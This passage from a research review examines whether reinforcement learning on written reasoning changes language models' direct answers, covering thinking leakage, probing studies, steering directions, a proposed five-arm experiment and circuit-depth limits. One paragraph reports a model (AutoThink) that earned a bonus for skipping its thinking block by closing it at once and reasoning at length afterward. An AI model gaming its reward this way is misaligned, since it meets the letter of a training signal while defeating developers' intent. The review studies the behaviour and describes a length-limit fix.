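| RL-trained, with the original's thinking directions | 0.244 | 4,200 | 3.9 |
| RL-trained, with the original's control directions | 0.361 | 6,200 | 10.0 |
| Original, with the RL-trained model's thinking directions | 0.300 | 4,500 | 5.3 |

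The first two scores differ slightly from those above because they come from new samples. Restoring the original thinking directions removed 75% of the gain from RL, compared with 22% for the control directions. The reverse exchange gave the original model half the gain without training. In both cases accuracy and length changed together, which links the gain to a way of writing.

The last intervention concerned attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The two modes' prompts differ only in the four tokens of the empty thinking block, so the heads that attend to those tokens must carry the signal to skip thinking. In Qwen3-8B, only seven of the 1,152 heads gave the block at least a tenth of their attention. When Zhu and colleagues prevented the 5% of heads that attend to it most from attending to it, the original model's activation shift rose to 0.78.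 Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads gave 0.03. Replacing the output of just one of the high-attention heads in the original model with that of the same head in the trained model reproduced 44% of the shift that RL had caused. RL seems to have weakened the model's response to the empty thinking block.

The reward depended only on the final answer, but rewarding correct answers was enough to encourage more thinking. Among replies to the same question, the correct ones were slightly more like thinking, ranking about three percentile points higher on the judge's score. Zhu and colleagues computed a single GRPO step from such replies and found that it moved the model toward thinking mode. When they shuffled the advantages among the replies to each question, the step moved the model less, and in the opposite direction.

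Another of their results suggests that the habit of reflecting doesn't fully explain the trained model's higher accuracy. They added the thinking direction to the original model's vectors at one layer until it used about as many reflection words as the trained model. Its accuracy was then 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the trained model. The remaining difference could come from new skill, or from parts of thinking mode that a single direction at a single layer doesn't capture.

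### Limits of the leakage evidence

Two features of the experiment limit what it implies about single passes. First, it used RL in no-think mode. Ordinary reasoning RL lets the model use its thinking block, so there is no suppressed thinking for training to bring back. Second, no test forced either the original or the trained model to answer directly, so the trained model's direct answers could have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

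The study also gives a reason to be careful with forced answers. On the first token of a reply, the two modes' predictions diverged by 17 to 20 nats, which means that no-think mode makes the words thinking mode would start with at least 20 million times less likely on average. On later tokens of the same text, the divergence was only 0.02 to 0.03 nats. A forced answer starts close to the first token, where the mode matters most. If training changes how a model responds to an empty block, its forced answers could change simply because the model is more or less inclined to start reasoning there.

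### Incomplete separation in hybrid models

Hybrid models can write out their reasoning in no-think mode even without reinforcement learning in that mode. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the released version of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024. It scored 24% in no-think mode, with replies averaging 4,062 tokens, and 63% in thinking mode, with replies averaging 11,394. They also had another model, gpt-oss-20b, judge replies from three Qwen3 models on three benchmarks. It classified 92–100% of the no-think replies as containing reasoning outside the thinking block. That category covers any step-by-step reasoning in the visible reply, so it may include ordinary worked solutions that did not come from thinking mode.

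Their training experiment is better controlled. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on long thinking examples, short no-think examples, or a mixture of both. On MATH-500, the copy trained only on no-think examples got 53.1% right with 430 tokens per reply. The mixture model got 77.4% right in no-think mode, but its replies were about seven times as long, at 2,971 tokens. Across the evaluation, its replies also contained more than 64,000 reflection words, while those of the no-think copy contained none. The 24-point gain therefore does not by itself show that learning to think improved the model's quick answers.

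Wang and colleagues reduced the leakage but could not remove it. Training on thinking examples first, adding more no-think examples, and using different questions for the two modes all helped. Together, these changes cut the average no-think reply on MATH-500 from 1,085 tokens to 585, with about the same accuracy.

Leakage can become extreme when the reward favours skipping the thinking block. Some developers give a larger reward for correct no-think answers, hoping the model will save its thinking for hard questions. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined one such model, the first-stage version of AutoThink, in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*. On AIME 2024, its no-think replies averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking replies 11,976. The model had learned to close the thinking block at once and reason at length afterward, which still earned the larger reward when the answer was correct.

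To prevent this, Gan and colleagues limited the length of no-think replies. A thinking-mode response ends with a short written solution after the thinking block, and the limit for each question was twice the average length of those solutions. A correct no-think reply within the limit earned a reward of 2, a wrong one −1, and any reply over the limit −2. They report that fewer than 10% of no-think replies then contained hidden thinking. The replies still contain written solutions, so this method doesn't train direct answers.

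These results bear on the choice between mode control and amortization. A bonus for skipping the thinking block creates an incentive to compress reasoning into fewer passes, but AutoThink's model earned the bonus by reasoning outside the block. Lai and Nissim thought models trained only in no-thinking mode might similarly make up for the missing block by expanding their written steps. When a model is free to write, RL seems to lengthen its replies more easily than it improves what the model can do in a single pass.

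### Thirteen checkpoints of a small model

Bangera and Gupta looked for changes inside a model during ordinary reasoning RL, in which the model writes out its reasoning. They used 13 public checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved every 200 training steps from step 200 to 2,600. On GSM8K, the share of correct first attempts rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more of the 128 problems tested.

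To test whether the model had become better at recognizing mistakes, the researchers took reasoning chains that led to the right answer and inserted an error in an early step, for instance by adding 3 to one of the numbers. The model then wrote the rest of the solution. The researchers trained simple classifiers (probes) to distinguish the chains with errors from the originals, using the model's internal vector at a later number that depended on the altered step. For this kind of error, the probes' AUC was between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, with a margin of error of about 0.044. Results for two other kinds of error varied just as little across checkpoints.

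Finding no change could also mean that the method can't detect changes, so Bangera and Gupta trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probes reached an AUC of 0.93 at the final answer token but were near chance at the tokens of the intermediate steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RL changes the model's output but not its internal reasoning about arithmetic errors.

The change at the answer token is weak evidence against mode control, because the model reaches that token only after writing the whole chain and can mostly copy a number it has already worked out. The probe also detects only that the vectors differ, and they might differ because the model became more confident or more consistent in its format. The finding would be a serious problem for mode control if the same change appeared when the model had to answer without a chain and made those answers more accurate,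 but Bangera and Gupta didn't test this.

The flat probes are weak evidence against spillover for a similar reason: the expected effect is small. If a typical problem takes four steps, each independently right with the same probability, that probability only has to rise from about 87.3% to 88.5% for accuracy to rise from 58.0% to 61.3%. A probe for inserted errors might miss such a change. It also measures whether the model registers a mistake, not whether it calculates correctly. The first checkpoint comes from step 200, so the comparison misses any changes at the start of training, when a model often changes fastest.

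This workshop paper studied one small model and one kind of problem. Its result at the reasoning steps was near chance, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured a large activation shift across whole replies. The difference in training may explain this, because their Qwen3 models had a suppressed thinking mode to recover, while OLMo-2-1B wrote its solutions in the same format throughout.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

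Mode control is related to a wider claim that RL adds no reasoning ability the starting model lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is right. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when $k$ was large. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

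For example, suppose the starting model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the starting model has a more than 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model could already produce the successful chains, and that RL makes it produce them more often. If so, its single passes could already carry out every step in those chains, and RL didn't need to improve them. But this doesn't rule out spillover. In the earlier example of a 20-step chain, raising each step's accuracy from 95% to 97% raised the whole chain's accuracy from 36% to 54%. With 16 attempts, both versions of the model would solve the problem more than 99% of the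 time, so pass@k at large $k$ can't detect that kind of improvement in single passes.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a starting model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, especially when given many attempts. They counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was right and another model judged its chain correct. By this measure, an RL-trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its starting model at every $k$ up to 1,024. This could mean that individual steps had become more accurate, as the spillover account requires, or equally that the model chose sound methods more often. The measure covers the chain as a whole, so it doesn't separate these explanations.

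Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make the criticism that bears most directly on single passes in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a 12-layer network from scratch on an artificial language of rewriting rules. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a", so the network could reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The training data contained only single steps like these. RL then rewarded the network for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step for some strings.

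The network learned to combine steps, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a" without first writing "bc". These compound steps eventually outnumbered single ones. Before RL, the network solved none of the problems in the two hardest sets, even with 1,024 attempts each. Afterward, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. RL had trained the network to do internally some of the work it used to write out, a small-scale form of amortization.

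To test whether the network had only memorized that "bae" becomes "a", Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, using new variable names for each problem. Four sets of 40 circuits were too long to simplify one step at a time. After RL, the model solved between 4 and 27 circuits in each set, and every solution used at least one valid compound step. The model also correctly applied a compound step that training had never required, on seven of the nine circuits where it came up. This step simplifies "X or (Y xor Y)" to "X", since "Y xor Y" is always false.

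This is good evidence that reasoning RL can make a model do more between one written result and the next, contrary to the strict form of mode control. But the tight token limit made skipping steps the only way to earn the reward on the harder problems. Reasoning models usually train with room for thousands of tokens, so they gain much less from skipping steps. The network also wrote several tokens for each compound step, including the part of the string it was about to replace, so a compound step took more than one pass. The tests didn't include solving a whole problem at once.

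### Directions that raise direct-prompt accuracy

If a model can have an ability that its usual replies don't use, it may also be able to do more than it shows when prompted for a direct answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, looked for such hidden abilities in two instruction-tuned models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The study didn't involve reinforcement learning.

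They first had the model write a chain for each question and saved its internal vector at every token, in one of the later layers. They then gave it the same question with an instruction to write only the answer. Before it replied, they replaced the vector at the last position of the prompt with one of the saved vectors. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the saved vector as recovering, and otherwise as failed. For each question, they averaged the two groups to get $c^+$ and $c^-$ and computed the direction

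$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-.$$

Finally, they rotated the direct prompt's last vector to point along $d$, without changing its length, and let the model reply.

| Average over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Written chain | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direct prompt, rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
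| Direct prompt, rotated to the task's average direction | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

A single change before the first token thus made the models more accurate than they were when they wrote out their usual chains of reasoning, and they wrote only about a tenth as much. If RL made a similar change to the vector at the end of the prompt, scores on direct prompts could rise a great deal without the model learning anything new about the subject. In that case, a rise in those scores would be weak evidence for amortization.

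However, the rotated models didn't always answer directly. On GSM8K, LLaMA wrote an average of 39 tokens, enough for a short calculation such as "$21 + $50 = $71". The rotation seems to have made the model reason briefly in writing on this task, even though it was told to give only the answer. On simpler tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions, it replied in about three tokens.

The directions may also have carried information that the direct prompt lacked. Mehrafarin and Konstas built each one from the question's own chain and used the correct answer to decide which vectors to include. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes", any vector that pushes the model toward "yes" counts as recovering. The resulting direction could therefore represent the answer rather than a method for finding it. Qwen's results on causal judgment questions fit this explanation. A probe barely separated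 recovering vectors from failed ones across questions (AUC 0.52), yet the directions raised accuracy to 86%.

Directions that didn't depend on the question's own chain and answer gave no improvement. Averaging the directions across a task's questions left accuracy about the same, even on the questions used to compute the average. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, which didn't help either. A more informative test would build the directions without using the correct answers and limit the reply to one token.

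## Predictions that separate the four views

Spillover and amortization could both explain a five-point rise in a model's direct accuracy during reasoning RL, but they differ on when the gain should appear and which problems should benefit. Atrophy predicts a fall and mode control predicts no change, but each also makes other predictions.

| | Spillover | Amortization | Atrophy | Mode control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
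| Direct accuracy | Rises* | Rises | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Timing | Rises and levels off with chain accuracy | Lags behind chain accuracy* and may outlast its rise | Falls as training goes on, even after chain accuracy levels off | Doesn't follow chain accuracy; no-think accuracy rises along with reply length* |
| Problems with short successful chains | Gain most* | Gain first and most*, with longer ones following | Lose less than multi-step problems the model could once answer directly | Same as other problems |
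| Untrained problems | Gain if they use the same small steps | Gain if they resemble problems solved in training* | May lose too | No change |
| Adding a length penalty | Little effect | Larger and earlier gain | Smaller loss | Shorter chains, same direct accuracy |
| A few direct-answer examples | Help about as much as they help the starting model | Help about as much as they help the starting model | Restore most of a loss of access, little of a loss of skill | Remove any apparent change |

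An asterisk marks a prediction that a published argument or result supports, sometimes only by analogy. The others are inferences from the mechanism behind each view, and its supporters might dispute them.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) provides the analogy for spillover. It examines models that choose actions for embodied agents such as robots. Some of the models learned to state a decision before explaining it. The explanation came too late to influence the decision, yet these models made better decisions than models trained without explanations. The paper concludes that learning to write the explanations improved the weights that also produce the decisions. But these models practiced immediate decisions throughout training, which ordinary reasoning RL never requires.

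The prediction that amortization lags is based on the rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues. Their network first got better at single steps. Compound steps became more common from about iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. If direct answers develop in a similar way, they should improve only after the written chains have become reliable. Spillover requires no delay, because an update that improves a small step in a chain immediately improves the same step in a direct answer.

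Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from questions it always gets right, which limits how long direct-answer accuracy can keep rising after chain accuracy levels off. With a length penalty, the model can still learn from these questions, because correct responses of different lengths earn different rewards. Amortization therefore predicts that this late rise in direct-answer accuracy will be clearest in runs with a length penalty.

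The prediction about short chains assumes that a model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass, a limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized. Direct answers should therefore have the most room to improve on problems that need few dependent steps, whichever view is right about the cause. Chain length is only a rough guide to how many such steps a problem needs, because models also repeat themselves and check their work.

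### Why the direction of change decides little

Two effects can also cancel. Suppose spillover helps a model answer easy problems directly while atrophy makes it worse at hard ones:

| Invented example | Problems | Direct accuracy before RL | Direct accuracy after RL | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 50% | 56% | 100 | 40 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 20% | 14% | 20 | 80 |
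| All | 2,000 | 35% | 35% | 120 | 120 |

Accuracy rises six points on easy problems and falls six points on hard ones, so the average stays at 35%. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the mode control view was right, although the model's answers had changed on 240 problems.

The average also depends on the mix of problems. For the same model, direct accuracy would rise from 41% to 43.4% on a test where 70% of the problems are easy, but fall from 29% to 26.6% on a test where 30% are easy. Two research groups could therefore report opposite effects of the same training even if neither made a mistake.

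A rise in overall accuracy can hide answers that got worse, so it helps to count the changes in each direction. Ballon and colleagues did this for the same model with an empty reasoning chain and with its full chain. Accuracy rose overall, but 7–11% of GPQA Diamond questions and 4–5% of MMLU-Pro questions went from right to wrong. Researchers can use the same count to compare two checkpoints that both have to answer directly.

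Some answers will change only because two options were almost equally likely and a small update reversed their order. Large test sets are also necessary. In the invented example, the six-point gain on easy problems has a sampling error of about 1.2 points. With 100 easy problems and the same proportions, the error would be about 3.7 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

### An experiment with five training arms

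A decisive experiment would start from one base model, preferably one with public pretraining data, and train five copies on the same questions:

1. Chain RL: the model writes its reasoning, and the reward depends only on the final answer.
2. Chain RL with a length penalty: the reward also falls as the chain gets longer.
3. Direct-answer RL: the model gets the same reward for correct answers but has to answer immediately.
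4. Supervised training: the model imitates the successful chains that the first copy wrote, in the order in which it wrote them.
5. Random reward: the model writes chains, but the reward has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

The direct-answer arm shows how much direct accuracy can improve with practice. Yu and colleagues built such a comparison by changing only the prompt. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used GRPO to train models to answer factual questions without reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 21.4% to 34.1% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. On SimpleQA, a much harder set, it stayed at about 4%. If direct practice makes no difference on a group of problems, we can learn little about spillover or amortization from a flat result after chain RL on that group.

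The supervised arm separates the effect of the written reasoning from the effect of reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that imitates only the model's own successful responses. Imitation improved faster at first but soon levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. Their explanation is that GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ responses are right, and some feature appears in $k^+$ of the right ones and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. The total advantage of the responses with this feature is then proportional to

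$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

For example, suppose 4 of 16 responses are right, and an invalid shortcut appears in one right response and nine wrong ones. The shortcut's rate is 0.25 among right responses and 0.75 among wrong ones, so the expression equals −0.5 and GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Imitation discards the wrong responses and learns the shortcut from one in four of the remaining examples. If the supervised and chain-RL arms showed the same change in direct accuracy, the text of the chains would be a more likely cause than RL's use of wrong responses.

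The random-reward arm measures changes that don't come from learning to answer correctly. He and colleagues used a pseudo-random bit that did not depend on the answer as the reward. Because the advantages are unrelated to the responses, the updates have no consistent direction on average, apart from effects of the algorithm such as clipping, but they can still accumulate as drift. Two of the three checkpoints that He and colleagues excluded because their forced answers did not depend on the chain came from random-reward runs, so this arm needs frequent checks that the model can still produce a usable answer.

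The experimenter would force direct answers from the starting model and every saved checkpoint, using the same prompt each time. Each test should record both accuracy and the log-probability of the right answer, since the probability may change before any answers do. Chain accuracy and the length of no-think replies should be measured at the same checkpoints. Several runs per arm with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

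An experiment comparing chain RL with direct practice can't match both updates and computing, because direct responses are so short. If a chain has 1,000 tokens and a direct answer has ten, matching generated tokens would give the direct-answer arm a hundred times as many responses. Matching updates is the better choice for this comparison. The experimenter could then compare the three arms that learn to reason in writing again, at equal chain accuracy.

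### Grouping the problems

An experimenter should group problems by both difficulty and the length of successful chains, because the two are easily confused. Ballon and colleagues found that shorter chains were more often right, but they couldn't control for difficulty, and models may write more on harder problems. An experimenter could take problems that the starting model solves in about half its written attempts and compare those with short successful chains to those with long ones. Problems that the model never solves would need a separate group.

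The experimenter should group problems by difficulty using different samples from those used to measure the change. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each problem right when it answers directly, and the experimenter labels the ones it happens to get right "easy". Its accuracy on the easy problems is 100% by construction. On a second try it would be about 50%, and the drop would look like severe atrophy even without any training in between.

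The test set should also include new problems of both trained and untrained kinds. To compare spillover and amortization more precisely, some should be single steps that appear often in the chains, such as 17 × 4, and others should combine those steps. For example, suppose the starting model gets 80% of single steps right directly. If errors were independent, it would get both steps of a two-step problem right 64% of the time. But it also has to combine them in one pass, so suppose its direct accuracy on two-step problems is 32%.

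After chain RL, the model's accuracy on single steps is 85%, which would give 72% for two independent steps. If the model is no better at combining steps than before, its direct accuracy on two-step problems should still be about half of that, or 36%. A score near 36% would favor spillover. A score of 50% would suggest that the model had also learned to do more of the chain in a single pass, as amortization requires. The calculation assumes that the difficulty of combining steps reduces accuracy by the same proportion before and after training, so the comparison with the direct-answer and random-reward arms is still necessary.

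### What to measure in the length-penalty arm

A model's chain can get shorter because the model reaches its answer sooner or only because it stops sooner. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) separated these possibilities by comparing runs after the same number of reasoning tokens. The study varied prompts and effort settings rather than training with a length penalty, but the method works for either. A prompt that asked Qwen3-14B to be concise and stated a token limit shortened its chains by 12–17%, but accuracy at the same number of tokens changed little and inconsistently.

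Another prompt, which asked for an early usable answer, did better, raising accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5% on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Much of the gain came from runs that finished earlier. On questions where neither run had finished, the new prompt's advantage was 2.7 points. Comparing only unfinished runs can exclude most questions, however. At 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs on GPQA Diamond were still going, and those questions are unlikely to be typical.

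In the five-arm experiment, accuracy at zero reasoning tokens is the most important measurement. Accuracy after the first 50 or 100 tokens would help show whether reasoning was moving toward the start of the response. A model forced to answer from a partial chain could copy a correct answer already written there, so the experimenter should also record whether the partial chain states the answer. He et al. did this for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME. With half the chain, the model's accuracy was 33.3%, and the retained text already contained the right answer 38.3% of the time. Accuracy well above the rate at which the text contains the right answer would show that the model was working out answers it had not yet written.

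### Results that would count against each account

Spillover would be doubtful if chain RL made the small written steps more accurate but left direct accuracy on the same steps unchanged. This result would count only if the direct-answer arm improved on those steps, showing that improvement was possible. A rise in direct accuracy no larger than the one in the random-reward arm would also count against spillover. A lack of gain on long competition problems would be much weaker evidence against it, since the account predicts little gain there.

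The strongest evidence against amortization would be if training with a length penalty made chains much shorter but left direct accuracy unchanged on every kind of multi-step problem that direct practice improved. If direct accuracy rose only as much as better single steps would predict, spillover would be the simpler explanation. A rise that began at the start of training, before the model solved many problems in writing, would also be hard to reconcile with amortization.

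If no group of problems showed a larger fall in direct accuracy after chain RL than after random rewards, the experiment would count against atrophy. If a fall did appear, a relearning test that gave the same examples to the starting model and all five trained copies would help show whether the model had lost the skill or only access to it. Because drift is one of the ways atrophy could happen, equal losses after chain RL and random rewards would be evidence against a special effect of written reasoning, but the model would still answer worse than before.

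The mode-control view's prediction is the easiest to refute. Its strict form would be contradicted by any change in direct accuracy that survived the relearning test and clearly exceeded the change in the random-reward arm. A rise in no-think accuracy with longer replies would not contradict it, because the thinking leakage that Zhu and colleagues described can produce that rise. A change limited to one prompt format would not contradict it either, so the experimenter should repeat the forced-answer test with at least one other format.

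The results might also favor different accounts for different problems. Problems that need one calculation could show spillover while long problems show no change, and the length penalty could add amortization only for problems with two or three steps. Reporting only one number per arm would hide these differences.

### Confounds in comparing released models

Comparing a released reasoning model with a released ordinary model is much cheaper than running this experiment, but the two usually differ in other ways, possibly including their pretraining, which affects what RL can do. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their network saw consecutive simplifying steps before RL. When it had seen few such sequences, it never reliably learned compound steps during RL. A control network saw simplifying steps about as often as a more successful network, but less often in sequence, and it did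 worse. Two models can therefore know the individual steps about equally well and still respond differently to the same RL.

Distillation can distort a comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. A developer may call a model a reasoning model when it has only imitated another model's chains, without any RL of its own. The ordinary model may have learned from text written by reasoning models, which would hide part of the effect of RL. Developers also often train a model on no-think answers after reasoning RL. If those answers are short, the model gets direct practice at answering in a single pass, which could repair atrophy or produce a gain that looks like amortization.

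Unfamiliar prompt formats can change scores even when the model's knowledge is the same. Ballon and colleagues found that 27% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains contained a LaTeX command that draws a box around an answer. This biased the model toward option A when it had to give a single letter, and its accuracy fell over the last 10% of the chain. Grading can also change scores. Yang and colleagues used another model to judge answers because exact matching rejected correct answers with different wording. A reasoning model that has learned one answer format might lose points on an exact-match test without having forgotten anything.

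Hidden reasoning is the main problem with published no-think scores. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) disputes the earlier view that Qwen3-4B's improvement in no-think mode came from newly unlocked reasoning ability, because the model could already use that ability in thinking mode. Shortening no-think replies reduces the problem, but even 50 tokens leave room for a short calculation.

Memorized answers can mislead direct tests in particular, because a model can recall the result of a long calculation without doing it. If "17 × 24 = 408" appeared often in the training data, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model can multiply. He and colleagues removed training problems that shared a sequence of words with their test problems. That filter can miss a reworded question, so Yang and colleagues searched for questions with similar meanings and had a language model check whether they asked for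 the same fact. Neither method checks the pretraining data. For calculations, an experimenter can change the numbers and test both models on problems that are unlikely to have appeared anywhere before.

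## How much reasoning one pass can hold

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights but not its number of layers. Any reasoning the model learns to do without writing has to fit into those layers, which limits how much spillover and amortization can improve direct answers. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, offers a way to define that limit.

### Fixed-depth computation

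Theorists model a pass through the network as a circuit, a set of simple operations (gates) that feed their results into one another. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, or the number of operations that have to happen one after another. For example, adding eight numbers one by one has a depth of seven, but adding pairs in parallel, then pairing and adding the sums until one is left, has a depth of three.

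*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarizes proofs that a transformer, the usual design of a language model, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it has to answer at once. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, and the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. Each gate may read any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote, which lets the circuit count. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought in this class.

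Circuits in TC⁰ have fixed depth, but they can still add long lists of numbers, multiply, divide and sort. They probably can't carry out an arbitrarily long series of steps in which each step depends on the last, such as following one-way links through a network to find out whether one point leads to another.

Writing out intermediate results removes the restriction. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes $T$ tokens can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates. For each token, the transformer looks up the values of one gate's inputs, computes the gate's output and writes it down.

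In theory, a handful of extra tokens adds little to what a model can compute in one pass. A chain of ten tokens, each 0 or 1, has only 1,024 possible contents. As Li and colleagues point out, a circuit can test all 1,024 at once and keep the consistent one, which makes it wider but not appreciably deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction can follow any process that updates a limited memory after each input symbol, using a number of written steps proportional to the input length.

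Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth of real models, counting only operations with at most two inputs. The bound is 4,490 for the smallest of the Gemma 3 models they analyzed and 11,662 for the largest. For the largest it follows the formula

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context, so doubling the context adds only 20 operations. These operations are much smaller than steps of reasoning, since adding up a thousand numbers already takes ten of them in a row.

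Redwood Research defines a related measure so that ordinary reinforcement learning, prompting and distillation leave it unchanged. This measure has grown slowly across open-weight models, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Reasoning RL can therefore change how well a model uses its depth but can't increase that depth.

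### The word problem

He and colleagues study this limit with a puzzle called the word problem. It uses a group, which here means a set of moves where doing any two in a row has the same effect as some single move in the set. Given $n$ moves, the task is to name the single move that has the same effect as doing them all in order.

In the group Z60, each move turns a dial with 60 positions. Turning it by 50 and then by 20 has the same effect as turning it by 10. The order of the turns makes no difference, so a circuit can add them all at once and keep the remainder after division by 60.

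In the group A5, the moves are 60 ways of rearranging five cards, and the order of the moves does matter. Suppose the cards start as ABCDE. One move shifts the first three cards one place to the right, with the third going to the front, and another does the same to the last three. Doing them in that order gives CAEBD, while the reverse order gives EABCD. A solver can still save time by combining neighbouring moves in pairs, which takes seven rounds for 128 moves. But longer inputs need more rounds than a transformer's fixed depth can provide.

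Nobody has proved that fixed-depth circuits can't solve the word problem for A5. That claim is equivalent to a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that TC⁰ does not contain NC¹. The results below for A5 depend on a slightly stronger form of this conjecture.

### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues use these circuits to define a limit on accuracy. Let $x$ be a random input of length $n$ and $y(x)$ its correct answer. The ceiling is the best accuracy of any circuit $C$ with depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates:

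$$\text{ceiling}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr\big[C(x) = y(x)\big].$$

The circuit may use random numbers. The definition has to fix $d$ and $s$ in advance, because for any one input length a large enough circuit could simply store every answer in a table. He and colleagues call circuits of fixed depth shallow, and they distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right. The ceiling can still be close to 1. If nearly all inputs contain at most three moves that do anything, a shallow circuit can pick out those three and combine them.
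- A task is average-case serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed share of long inputs. The group S5, which contains all 120 rearrangements of five cards, is an example. A circuit can tell whether the result takes an odd or an even number of swaps, which rules out half the answers, but it can then only guess. Its accuracy is 1/60 instead of 1/120.
- A task is maximally serial if shallow circuits do essentially no better than guessing on long inputs. The word problem for A5 with random moves is of this kind, with a ceiling of about 1/60.

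They then prove three theorems that hold for any transformer weights, and therefore for any training method. All three use the fact that running a transformer a fixed number of times is still a shallow computation, because joining the circuits for the separate passes end to end gives a circuit whose depth is also fixed.

The Necessity theorem applies when an experimenter replaces a model's finished chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler. The passes that wrote the chain then no longer affect the answer, which is produced by a simple procedure that supplies the new text and one pass that answers. Together these form a shallow circuit, so accuracy without the chain's content can't exceed the ceiling.

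According to the Depth theorem, no shallow computation can write a close imitation of a chain that lifts accuracy well above the ceiling. Suppose a shallow imitator wrote chains whose probabilities differed from the model's by at most $\eta$ for any set of chains, averaged over inputs. Giving the model those chains would lower its accuracy by no more than $\eta$. But the imitator and the answering pass are together shallow, so the resulting accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, and

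$$\text{accuracy with chain} - \text{ceiling} \le \eta.$$

If a model gets 90% of long A5 problems right, $\eta$ has to be at least about 0.88.

Locality holds because a model produces its final answer in one pass over the question and the finished chain. That pass is a shallow circuit, so whenever the answer is right, a shallow circuit can compute it from those two texts. The chain must already contain any sequential work that the answer requires and one pass can't do.

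For long, maximally serial problems, these theorems rule out amortization altogether. The compression methods described earlier have the same limit, because their final models also answer without a chain of thought. On a task with a ceiling of 1, direct accuracy could be anywhere from zero to perfect under the theorems, so only an experiment can show what training does.

### What small networks learned

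He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, most with four layers, on inputs of 8 to 128 moves. Some learned to write the combined effect of the moves up to each point in the sequence. On A5 these networks scored 1.000 at every length. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced these written steps, the networks scored between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the 0.0167 expected from guessing.

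Reinforcement learning didn't change this. The researchers partially trained four-layer networks on written chains for 32 moves, then rewarded only correct final answers, using GRPO, PPO or RLOO. Afterward, the networks scored 0.709 to 0.804 with the chain and 0.014 to 0.019 without it.

Other networks had to give the combined effect of all the moves so far at each move in the input, without a chain. On A5, networks with two layers stayed at least 90% accurate through about the first 8 moves, those with four layers through about 30, and those with eight through about 110. They tracked far more moves than they had layers, so they must have combined several moves in a layer, perhaps by the pairwise method described above.

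The ceiling therefore doesn't explain all of the failures on A5. Four layers can handle about 30 moves, yet the accuracy of chain-trained networks with four layers fell to chance even on inputs of eight moves. The RL-trained networks were tested on 32 moves, which is also close to the length that a network of their size could handle directly. They had learned to solve the problem in writing but had gained little of the direct skill their architecture could support.

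A4 × Z5, one of the groups with a ceiling of 1, also has 60 moves, and a shallow circuit can solve it using a more complicated method than adding.

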